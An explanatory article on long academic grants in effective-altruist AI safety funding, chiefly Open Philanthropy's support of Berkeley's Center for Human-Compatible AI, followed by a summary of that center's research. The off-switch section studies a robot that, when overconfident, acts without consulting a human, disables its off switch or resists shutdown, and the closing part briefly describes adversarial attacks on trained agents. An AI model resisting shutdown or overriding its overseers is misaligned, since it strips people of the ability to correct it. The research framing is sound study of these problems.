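# Long-term academic grants in effective-altruist AI safety funding

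## What a long academic grant is and why a funder would make one

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Much of the charitable money behind it comes from donors associated with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the work that does the most good for the money or time spent. A long academic grant pays a university for several years of work in the field by a whole center, one professor or a single doctoral student. In August 2016, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*).

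Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest EA-associated funder of AI safety. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger put its 2025 giving at over $1 billion across all causes, including more than $200 million from other donors. Technical AI safety received $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024.

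Several smaller funders work alongside Open Philanthropy, including the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy's safety grants tended to range from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions, according to *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, which left people who needed less to apply elsewhere. A university center needs a grant of that larger size, so few EA funders could found one.

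### How the money reaches a university

Open Philanthropy's staff usually wrote that they had "recommended" a grant. Holden Karnofsky, then the organization's head, explained the word in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. A grant investigator proposed the award, Karnofsky and Tuna approved it, and in most cases Good Ventures then paid.

The university can take the money as a research grant or as a gift. A research grant normally carries a budget, a stated purpose and a duty to report back, while a gift leaves the professor freer. Open Philanthropy used both terms at Berkeley. It recommended a grant of $2,587,634 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's lab to buy computing power, and a gift of $775,000 for Anca Dragan's InterACT Laboratory.

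The distinction also affects how much research the money buys, because universities commonly charge less overhead on gifts, or none. Overhead is a percentage that universities add to the direct cost of research to pay for buildings, accounting and administration. For $1 million of research, a funder pays $1.15 million at a rate of 15 percent and $1.55 million at 55 percent, which is in the range that large American universities ask federal agencies to pay.

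The grant term is the number of years a funder intends one award to cover. When it ends, the funder decides whether to renew, with no obligation to do so. A professor with one year of money cannot safely promise a student five years of support. Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason in 2016, saying its staff expected long-term support to make it easier for Russell to recruit. Five years is not an extraordinary term for a foundation, though. Russell already had about $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, spread over ten years.

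### The calendar of one PhD

Suppose a professor receives a five-year award in August 2016 and wants to spend part of it on a new doctoral student. The dates below are illustrative, for a student who finishes in five years without delays.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | The award begins |
| Winter 2016–17 | The student applies and the department admits |
| Autumn 2017 | The student starts |
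| August 2021 | The award ends |
| Summer 2022 | The student graduates |
| Autumn 2022 | The graduate starts a first job |
| Summer 2028 | If that job is a professorship, the graduate's own first student finishes |

The wait at the start comes from the academic year. According to *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a student who applies in one autumn begins in the next, almost a year later. The length of study varies more, and *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* gives a range of three to seven years, depending on the country. With seven years of study, the student in the table graduates in 2024.

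Even on the five-year schedule, the award ends a year before the first student recruited under it graduates, so the funder has to decide on renewal without seeing a complete result of the kind it paid for. This is the main reason academic grants are hard to judge early.

Training a researcher who can set an agenda for others takes longer than producing a paper. A professor can move existing students to a new subject in the first month, and *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* estimates that testing one idea by experiment might take about six months of work. The same essay estimates that someone who starts a PhD ten years before the critical period would have around five years left to work as a research lead.

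### Three meanings of "long-horizon"

People call a grant "long-horizon" when it lasts a long time, when its results come late, or when the funder believes that transformative AI is far off. (Transformative AI is AI that changes civilization at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.) People often confuse these three meanings, which matters when judging a funder.

The contract sets a grant's term, but the payoff lag, meaning the time between the award and the results the funder hoped for, depends on the work. Steinhardt's computing grant lasted three years, but a lab can use new processors as soon as they are running. A one-off payment for a summer course has a term of months, and if it draws an undergraduate into the field, its main result may be ten years away.

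Timelines, the field's term for beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive, are a separate matter. A funder with short timelines can still rationally pay for slow work if the work's expected value is high enough. Let *L* be the payoff lag in years, and *S(L)* the probability that transformative AI has not arrived after *L* years. If the result is worth *V* when it comes before transformative AI and nothing otherwise, its expected value today is *V* × *S(L)*.

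In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so *S*(5) is 0.8 and the book keeps 80 percent of its value. His median year is 2038, so a project with a twelve-year lag keeps about half its value. Before the discount, it must be twice as valuable as an immediate project for the two to be worth the same. That discount is significant, but good projects are often more than twice as valuable as the alternatives.

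The discount is much steeper with shorter timelines. Ord reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, gives 2030 as his median date for systems that match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. On that view, a five-year PhD begun in autumn 2026 will more likely than not finish after such systems exist.

The formula leaves out at least two things. One is that a dollar may do more good in some scenarios than in others. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney separates how likely different timelines are from where one can have more impact, and thinks the second question has had far less attention. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which researchers at the think tank Forethought present as a rough note, concludes that people who can do direct work now have the most leverage over the risk of an AI takeover if AI research becomes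 fully automated within a few years. Funders, it concludes, have more leverage if this happens around 2035, because new projects and newly trained people take time to absorb money.

The formula also assigns no value to late work. Vladimir Nesov (2025) disputes this in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, arguing that an unfinished research agenda can still show later AI-assisted researchers which direction to take. His argument may mean that a half-written theory keeps some of its value, but it applies much less to a student who is only partly trained.

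### The claim that funders prefer quick returns

The claim under test is that EA-funded AI safety favors work that produces results within a year or two and neglects work that needs five years or more. Because the claim is about how long work takes to produce results, a long grant term does not refute it, nor do a funder's short timelines prove it.

Ord is the most prominent person to make a similar argument. He thinks the people already working on AI risk are hedging strongly against AI arriving early, and may even be betting on it. He writes that they are "likely underrating types of work that need five or more years" to pay off. His examples include founding a research field, foundational research, completing a PhD and training promising students, most of which is work that universities do. He admits that he isn't sure, since it is hard to know the full portfolio. In an August 2026 interview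 with Robert Wiblin, he was still urging governments to hedge against early AI while building institutions and technical approaches that may need many years.

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* makes a similar complaint about careers. It argues that early-career safety researchers undervalue doctorates, and recalls that people in the community were often surprised to meet someone doing one. This is an anecdote about attitudes and gives little evidence of where the money went.

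Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, describes itself differently. Berger calls its approach to AI diversified across many possible futures. But he adds that its leaders have lately paid "more focused attention to the possibility of short timelines" and are looking for ways to act with greater urgency. So the claim may fit 2026 better than 2016.

Some people accept the description but don't think it is a fault. In a reply to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five, and concluded that most people should focus on short timelines. The same commenter expects work aimed at early AI to stay useful if AI comes late, and thinks this is less true in practice of work aimed at late AI if AI comes early. Another denied that the field hedges well against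 early AI, because many people research problems other than alignment on the assumption that there will be time to solve them. Critics have also accused Open Philanthropy of having timelines two to three times longer than those of the typical safety researcher. These claims conflict, and none of the people making them counted grants. Settling the matter requires examining the actual awards and the share of the money that went to slow work.

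### The case for paying early and waiting

In a 2014 essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss), Ord asked which kinds of work are worth more when done early. He started with a reason to delay. People foresee distant dangers poorly, so a researcher who starts early may choose the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or do something that others would have done anyway with better tools. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

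Other work is more valuable when done early. Correcting a wrong course helps more the sooner it happens, and lasting self-improvement, such as education, can be used for more years. Growth compounds, so an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of labor later. Ord also considered what he called serial depth, meaning that some research has to proceed in stages that extra staff cannot run in parallel, but he was least certain about this factor. He concluded that the following decade should go mainly to course setting, self-improvement and growth, with more direct research in the decades after that.

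The caveats in Ord's essay support funding an academic center in 2016, although the essay can seem to count against it because a center does direct research. Ord wrote that early research may be necessary to give the subject enough academic credibility to attract mainstream researchers, in which case its value lies in the growth that follows. This is nearly the argument for CHAI. He also credited Owen Cotton-Barratt with a separate argument that each extra unit of early research counts for more if the danger comes sooner than expected, because few people will have worked on it by then.

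The main weakness of the argument is that it depends on having plenty of time. Ord assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of 174 experts. Their median date for a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a group of leading researchers. In 2026, Ord's own median was twelve years away. His multipliers are also guesses. He suggested that labor spent on growth or on finding a better direction might be worth ten times as much. Forethought's researchers put the EA community's historical growth at 10 to 25 percent a year, which compounds to between 2.6 and 9.3 times over a decade. Only the top of that range is close to tenfold, and a funder with five years left would get growth of about three times at best.

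Open Philanthropy's approach to giving offered another reason to tolerate a long wait. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) argued that a funder should accept even a greater than 90 percent chance that a grant will fail if its expected value is high enough. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of philanthropy's total impact and make up for the many failures. In a talk published the next year (Open Philanthropy, 2017), he called this a consistent theme of the organization's work. Starting an academic field suits this approach because most attempts may achieve little, but one that succeeds can train researchers for decades.

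Hits-based giving makes failure hard to recognize. If each grant has a 10 percent chance of success and the outcomes are independent, a funder who makes ten of them has a 35 percent chance of seeing no success. It therefore takes a long time to tell an unlucky funder from an incompetent one, and longer when each result takes a decade. Peter Wildeford noticed this problem within months and, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016), offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry out a study to count the hits. Hits-based giving also supports accepting risk, but it doesn't favor slow grants over fast ones that are equally likely to fail.

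To prefer academic centers, a funder needs evidence about how fields grow. When Open Philanthropy made the CHAI grant in 2016, its staff were drawing on an unfinished inquiry into field-building. Their impression was that new academic centers are "a very common part of successful philanthropic efforts to build new fields." They reasoned, plausibly, that a center gives curious researchers somewhere to learn the subject and that a major university's name makes the subject respectable. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published historical case studies of early field growth the following year.

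However, the staff's impression is about how often successful fields had a center, while a donor wants to know how often a field succeeds after someone funds one. If 90 percent of successful efforts and 90 percent of failed efforts included a center, having one would not predict success. Case studies can include failures, but a few hand-picked histories won't yield a reliable success rate, and nobody can rerun a field's history without its donors to see what would have happened.

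## The grants that founded and sustained the Center for Human-Compatible AI

### The decision to fund a center at Berkeley

Open Philanthropy drew on the history of other fields when it decided to fund CHAI, but much of its case was about Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the most popular textbooks on AI. Open Philanthropy considered him more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior, mainstream academic it knew of. Its staff also thought that he communicated well and had a good reputation throughout the field. They had talked with him about funding his work several times before 2016, the year they made AI risk a major priority and began to discuss a center in concrete terms. CHAI's public notice of the award, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), came out on 29 August.

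Russell brought in seven other professors as co-investigators and collaborators. Three were at Berkeley: Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan in computer science, and Tom Griffiths in psychology and cognitive science. The other four were computer science professors, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at the University of Michigan. All seven were full professors except Abbeel and Dragan, who were earlier in their careers. Professors with permanent posts can keep supervising students after a grant ends, which matters when the grant is meant to build a field.

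The topics they might work on were mostly basic research, which nobody could reasonably expect to finish in a year or two. One was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from how they behave. Another was how a machine should pursue a goal containing terms that nobody has fully defined, such as "health" or "death." The group also listed the structure of human values, given that people reason imperfectly and act inconsistently, and the properties of an ideal value system.

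Open Philanthropy hoped that the center would draw in curious researchers, make the subject respectable, and let people already in the field spend more time on it and do better work. Giving existing researchers more time could produce results within months, but recruiting people and changing a discipline's view of a subject take years.

The award averaged $1.11 million a year. Russell estimated that the center, with full funding, could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later grow to roughly $7 million a year. That average would cover between 56 and 74 percent of the first-year budget and 16 percent of the later one.

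### Whether the center needed Open Philanthropy

In 2016, Russell had the Leverhulme grant, a smaller one from the Future of Life Institute, and about $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the American military's research funder. But Open Philanthropy understood that he had already committed most of this money, or soon would, and that he would not announce a center without substantial new funding. Its staff knew of no other donor who would consider giving a large amount in the near future.

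One possible exception was a National Science Foundation Expedition grant that Russell had applied for, worth roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result because competition was severe and its staff did not expect a decision until at least a few months after the final proposal deadline in January 2017.

These facts are good evidence that CHAI would not have opened in 2016 without Open Philanthropy, but weaker evidence that the research would not have happened at all. Russell was already working on the subject, and a successful Expedition application would have brought him $700,000 to $1 million a year, close to what Open Philanthropy gave. The grant's clearest effect was probably to start the center sooner and with more secure funding.

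### Timelines at Open Philanthropy in 2016

Three months before the grant, Karnofsky wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that he saw at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036. He called this view moderately robust. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1 percent or more.

Under Karnofsky's detailed definition, AI would qualify if it could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, at a cost similar to that of hiring people. It would also qualify if it could replace human scientists in developing a technology that changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He thought the only defensible position on dates was very high uncertainty, and found it plausible that some forms of advanced AI were hundreds of years away.

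He gave little weight to expert surveys. In the one he found most useful, from 2014, the median answer implied a 10 percent chance of AI that could do most human professions by 2024, and the mean answer implied the same chance by 2034. But he suspected that the respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts they could investigate.

If the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is exactly 10 percent, spread evenly over the 20 years, then *S*(5) is 0.975 and *S*(10) is 0.95, so a project with a ten-year payoff lag keeps 95 percent of its value. Karnofsky gave 10 percent as a minimum, but even at 30 percent the same project keeps 85 percent. A funder with these beliefs had no strong reason to avoid an academic center because of the delay.

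Karnofsky wrote that without the 10 percent forecast, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but a lower priority. He considered 20 years an urgent deadline by the standards of philanthropy, because he thought foundations were well suited to supporting fields and institutions steadily over long periods. A five-year grant to a university was compatible with that deadline, since a student who entered Berkeley in 2017 and graduated in 2022 would still have had 14 years to work before the 20 years ended.

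### The forecast for CHAI's first two years

According to its *Internal Forecasts*, Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts about its grants in early 2016 so that it could later check their accuracy. For CHAI, its staff gave a 50 percent chance that two years later both of these would be true: the center would be spending at least $2 million a year, and at least one of their technical advisors would think it had a reasonably good reputation.

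Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the outcome of the forecast, but CHAI's spending suggests that it narrowly failed to come true. The center spent about $1.45 million in 2018 and $2 million in 2019. The 2018 total may leave out help that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an outside nonprofit, gave CHAI with Open Philanthropy's money. Even if the nonprofit had spent its entire first CHAI grant that year, the total would have been only about $1.85 million. However, the forecast concerned the rate of spending around August 2018, so it could still have come true if spending rose sharply late in the year. The advisors probably did think well enough of the center, since Open Philanthropy later renewed the grant for a larger amount.

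If the forecast did fail, that is little evidence about the staff's judgment, because they gave a probability of 50 percent. Open Philanthropy measures the accuracy of its forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

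*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that Open Philanthropy staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and scored 743 of them as true or false. Their average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time. The probabilities they gave were mostly close to how often the events happened, but only slightly more than half of the predictions they made with at least 90 percent confidence came true.

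Prieto cautioned that the person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and could unintentionally resolve an ambiguous case in their own favor. Prieto also noted that when a grant might be renewed, staff typically waited to score its predictions until they investigated the renewal. On that schedule, a CHAI forecast that came due in August 2018 might not have been scored until 2020 or later.

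A bigger problem for judging long grants is that staff made few long-range predictions. About half were for two years ahead or less, and only 13 percent were for four years or more. Prieto found no clear sign that the longer-range predictions were less accurate, but he thought staff might have avoided distant questions that seemed especially hard. The CHAI forecast was also short-range. It covered the center's budget and reputation two years into a five-year award, but the results that would justify the award were new researchers and a more established field. Staff could have predicted every center's second-year budget correctly and still been wrong about which centers were worth founding.

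### The money after 2016

After the founding award, Open Philanthropy made grants to the university and to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which spent the money on CHAI's behalf. The table shows the amounts after amendments.

| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Five years | Launch of the center |
| July 2017 | BERI | $403,890 | Unspecified | Contractors, part-time staff and BERI's core staff |
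| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Unspecified | Machine learning engineers |
| 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 | Two years | Graduate students and postdocs |
| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 | Two years | Machine learning researchers and continued support |
| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 | Five years | Research and student training |
| February 2022 | BERI | $1,126,160 | Unspecified | Computing cluster and a part-time administrator |
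| After February 2022 | BERI | $1,050,000 | Two years | Interns |

These awards total about $21.2 million, of which $17.7 million went to the university. The two five-year awards make up more than four-fifths of the money, although most of the grants were shorter or had no stated term.

Open Philanthropy described the small 2019 grant to Berkeley as a supplement to the founding award. It paid for research by graduate students and postdocs. The much larger renewal dates from January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, and averages $2.4 million a year, more than twice the rate of the first award. Part of the renewal's total came later, since Open Philanthropy updated the amount in April 2024. The update probably added around $600,000, because Open Philanthropy's grants to CHAI had come to a little over $17.1 million by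 June 2022.

Open Philanthropy renewed the grant about seven months before the first award was due to end. At that point, a student who had started in autumn 2017 would have been in the fourth year of a PhD. The center by then had a record of more than four years of papers and hiring.

Open Philanthropy's public explanation for the renewal was much shorter than the one it gave in 2016. It wrote that the multi-year commitment and increased funding would let CHAI expand its research and student training, but it published no new forecast, budget estimate or assessment of the first award. Its staff may well have examined all of this privately, but outsiders cannot tell what persuaded them to double the funding. That is a loss, because the renewal was their best chance to explain how they judge a center whose main results are still years away.

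CHAI's spending fell to $1.65 million in 2020, about 20 percent below plan, and to $1.25 million in 2021, at least partly because of the pandemic. At the end of 2021, the center had around $11 million in cash and pledges, enough for about six years at the $1.75 million it planned to spend in 2022. That planned budget was a quarter of Russell's figure of $7 million a year.

By 2021, Open Philanthropy's money was probably no longer limiting the center's growth, but hiring or professors' time for new students may have been. This makes the case for doubling the award look weaker in hindsight, at least if the aim was rapid growth. But a large reserve helps a university group even when it goes unspent for a while, because professors can admit doctoral students without worrying about the next renewal.

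### How BERI spent money on CHAI's behalf

BERI is a nonprofit outside the university that hires people and buys things for academic groups working on existential risk. Andrew Critch helped launch both BERI and CHAI while on leave from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, and in March 2018 he accepted a post as CHAI's first research scientist, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

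The reason for using BERI was Open Philanthropy's impression that universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical, administrative and other support (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*). For example, if a doctoral student needs a programmer for four months, the university may have to create a post, fit it to a pay grade and advertise it before anyone can start. By then, the student may have moved on. BERI could hire a programmer directly on contract and lend the person's time to CHAI.

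Open Philanthropy made its first grant for BERI's collaboration with CHAI in July 2017. BERI had already helped CHAI with web development and organizing events, and Open Philanthropy's staff expected that it might later hire research engineers, software developers or illustrators. By January 2019, conversations with professors and students had persuaded the staff that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* describes the grant they recommended for BERI to hire engineers temporarily or permanently. Another grant followed in November 2019, which Open Philanthropy described as one year of support for machine learning researchers and two years of support for CHAI.

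Open Philanthropy also paid BERI to set up an in-house cluster for CHAI, buy computing resources and hire a part-time system administrator to help run the cluster. BERI later used another Open Philanthropy grant to give CHAI's interns stipends, software and computing.

Most of this spending could produce results sooner than the core awards. An engineer, for example, can speed up an experiment within weeks. About a sixth of the $21.2 million went through BERI, so even the best-known long academic grant came with substantial faster-acting support. The two kinds of funding also depended on each other, because machine learning students get more done with a cluster, which is of little use without students to run experiments on it.

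Using BERI also had drawbacks. Part of the 2017 grant went to running a second organization, since it paid BERI's core staff to manage the hiring and deal with CHAI. CHAI also remained just as dependent on its main donor, Open Philanthropy, which funded both organizations. Open Philanthropy evidently still found the model worth repeating. In 2017 its staff had thought it plausible that BERI could help other universities, and they later gave it small grants to support Dragan's laboratory, a governance group at Oxford and the Algorithmic Alignment Group led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In October 2023 they gave BERI another $70,000 to add more groups to its university collaboration program, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program*, a copy of the grant record. The program offers services that university groups would find difficult or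 impossible to get through normal channels.

### Funding since the renewal's term ended

The five-year renewal ended around January 2026. No third core grant to CHAI is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that the center has lost its funding. The reserve it held at the end of 2021 would have lasted until early 2028 at the planned rate of spending, or until about the end of 2026 if the center grew. Open Philanthropy gave CHAI more money in 2024. Funders often let a university spend what is left after a grant's term ends, so the second award may still be partly funding CHAI.

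There is firmer evidence of support shortly before the term ended. The grant for interns started at $500,000, and Open Philanthropy had more than doubled it by May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* shows that the $775,000 gift for Dragan's laboratory dates from February 2025. That gift supports one of CHAI's founding investigators rather than the center.

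If Coefficient Giving has decided not to renew, CHAI will have trouble finding a replacement among EA donors. By June 2022 CHAI had received nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a little over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which runs the LTFF. Open Philanthropy had given about 95 percent of the total from all three funders. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's staff had seen no other large donor for the center, and six years later no other EA funder had become one.

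## What the Center for Human-Compatible AI produced

CHAI's research began with an objection to what Stuart Russell calls the "standard model" of AI, in which engineers usually give a system a fixed objective and the system pursues it as well as it can. This works badly when people state the objective wrongly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from Russell's textbook. If a vacuum robot earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt, its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up over and over.

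CHAI proposed a different model, described in *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020). The machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer, but it is uncertain what they prefer and uses their behavior as evidence.

### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical version of this idea. It has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game and defined it by these elements:

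- *S*, the possible states of the world
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions open to the human and the robot
- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- Θ, the possible values of a parameter θ that describes what the human wants
- *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive
- *P*₀(*s*₀, θ), the probability of each starting state and each θ
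- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards

The game begins with a random draw of *s*₀ and θ from *P*₀. Only the human observes θ, but the robot knows *P*₀. In every round, both players observe the state and choose an action, then receive the same reward and observe what the other did. The best pair of policies has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

The robot learns about θ from the human's actions. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if the machine were not there. In an assistance game, the human has a reason to teach the robot, because both receive a higher reward when the robot has a better estimate of θ.

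Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a small example. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human moves first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that staples are better and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they are worth only 1.00, but the robot can infer that she values the two about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

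In a simulation of teaching, a program rather than a real person played the human and steered a robot around a grid. The robot inferred which areas were valuable, then acted alone. Over 500 random sets of preferences, it did better after a demonstration designed to teach than after one that only collected as much reward as possible.

Finding the best policies is hard in larger games. The same paper proves that the problem is equivalent to one faced by a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state of the world. This makes it exponentially easier than the general problem for two players with private information. However, the number of hidden states is still the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible goals.

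### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective can have a reason to stop people from turning it off when it misbehaves, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined when a robot would leave its off switch enabled.

In their model, the robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. The human knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it, called its belief. The robot can do one of three things:

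- act at once and bypass the human, which is worth E[*U*], the expected value of *U*
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- defer, by announcing the action and letting the human decide

A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and presses the switch if it is negative, so deferring to her is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot defers.

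The result holds for any belief the robot has about *U*. Since max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than *U* or 0, its expected value is never smaller than E[*U*] or 0. Deferring to a rational human is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. The robot benefits because the human's choice reveals the sign of *U*.

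The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The table below keeps the values +10 and −20 but changes the probability that the robot assigns to +10. The last column gives the human error rate at which deferring stops being the best option, assuming the rate is fixed and the robot knows it.

| Robot's probability of +10 | Act | Switch off | Defer to a perfect human | Human error rate at which the robot stops deferring |
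|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 43%, then switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 18%, then acts |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 2%, then acts |

A robot that is 99 percent sure will override a human who errs more than about one time in 50. Overriding the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

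They use a more realistic model of error, in which the human makes more mistakes when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability π(*U*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is the slope of π, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The term σ² E[π′(*U*)] is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's choice depends strongly on *U*. The term |μ| Pr(*C*) is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random. When Δ is negative, the robot stops deferring.

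So far the robot's belief has been accurate, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the belief as subjective, so it can be wrong. Suppose the true probability of +10 is 0.6, but the robot believes it is 0.99. With a perfect human, the robot still defers because it calculates that deferring is worth 9.9 and acting 9.7, and she stops the action when it is harmful. If she errs 5 percent of the time, she is still a much better judge than the robot, but it calculates that deferring is worth only 9.4 and acts without consulting her. The true expected value of acting is −2, while that of deferring is 5.3.

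CHAI has conceded this point. Russell wrote in 2020 that a robot with a wrong prior could become wrongly certain that it knows human preferences, and could then resist being shut down. He claimed only that the paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem and made it easier to discuss, because researchers can now say which of its assumptions fail. He also concluded from a related CHAI paper, *Should robots be obedient?*, that economic pressure for efficiency will tend to produce systems that sometimes ignore their users, because a system performs best when it is neither perfectly obedient nor perfectly stubborn.

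Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. Making the robot as uncertain as possible therefore does not solve the problem. The researchers also assumed that the robot can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. If it has another source, it may disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

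Inverse reward design, a later line of CHAI work, tries to give a robot the right amount of uncertainty about its objective. The robot treats the objective that people wrote down as imperfect evidence of what they want, reliable mainly in the situations it saw in training, so it acts cautiously in unfamiliar ones. This only partly solves the problem, because an engineer who cannot write down the right objective may also fail to write down a good prior.

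### A building assistant in Minecraft

For years, researchers solved assistance games only on a very small scale. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) report in *AssistanceZero* that earlier studies had around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons on a small grid. They built a much larger game in a version of Minecraft, where players build with blocks. The human sees the plan of a house, and the assistant tries to help without seeing it. The building space measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain a point each time either one places or removes a block correctly, and lose a point each time either one does so incorrectly.

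A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this game. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then adapted AlphaZero, a program that plans its moves in Go and chess by simulating what could happen next. AlphaZero requires the result and reward of every move, which a building assistant lacks because both depend on the human's goal. Their version, AssistanceZero, therefore uses a neural network to predict the house plan and the human's next action.

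Training also required a simulated human. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions, and an experienced player helped in half of the sessions. They then built a model that imitates these people and plans ahead. For comparison, they trained another assistant to predict human actions and then to imitate the experienced helper, which is roughly how companies start to train chatbots.

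| Assistant | Simulated human's actions per house | Share of house built by assistant | Average rating by real people, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained by imitation | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The ratings come from an experiment in which each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each AI assistant and with the expert, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants particularly liked how the assistant learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others that were wrong for the same reason.

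The experiment shows that assistance games can work with real people and a vast number of possible goals. It gives much weaker evidence that they beat the methods used in industry, because the comparison assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate. The researchers also did not test a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered difficult to apply to the game.

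### Attacks on game-playing programs

CHAI also studied how trained systems fail. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked programs that controlled simulated robots. They trained opponents whose behavior looked almost random but who won by causing these programs to fail. The programs were not especially strong, so more capable ones might have resisted the attack.

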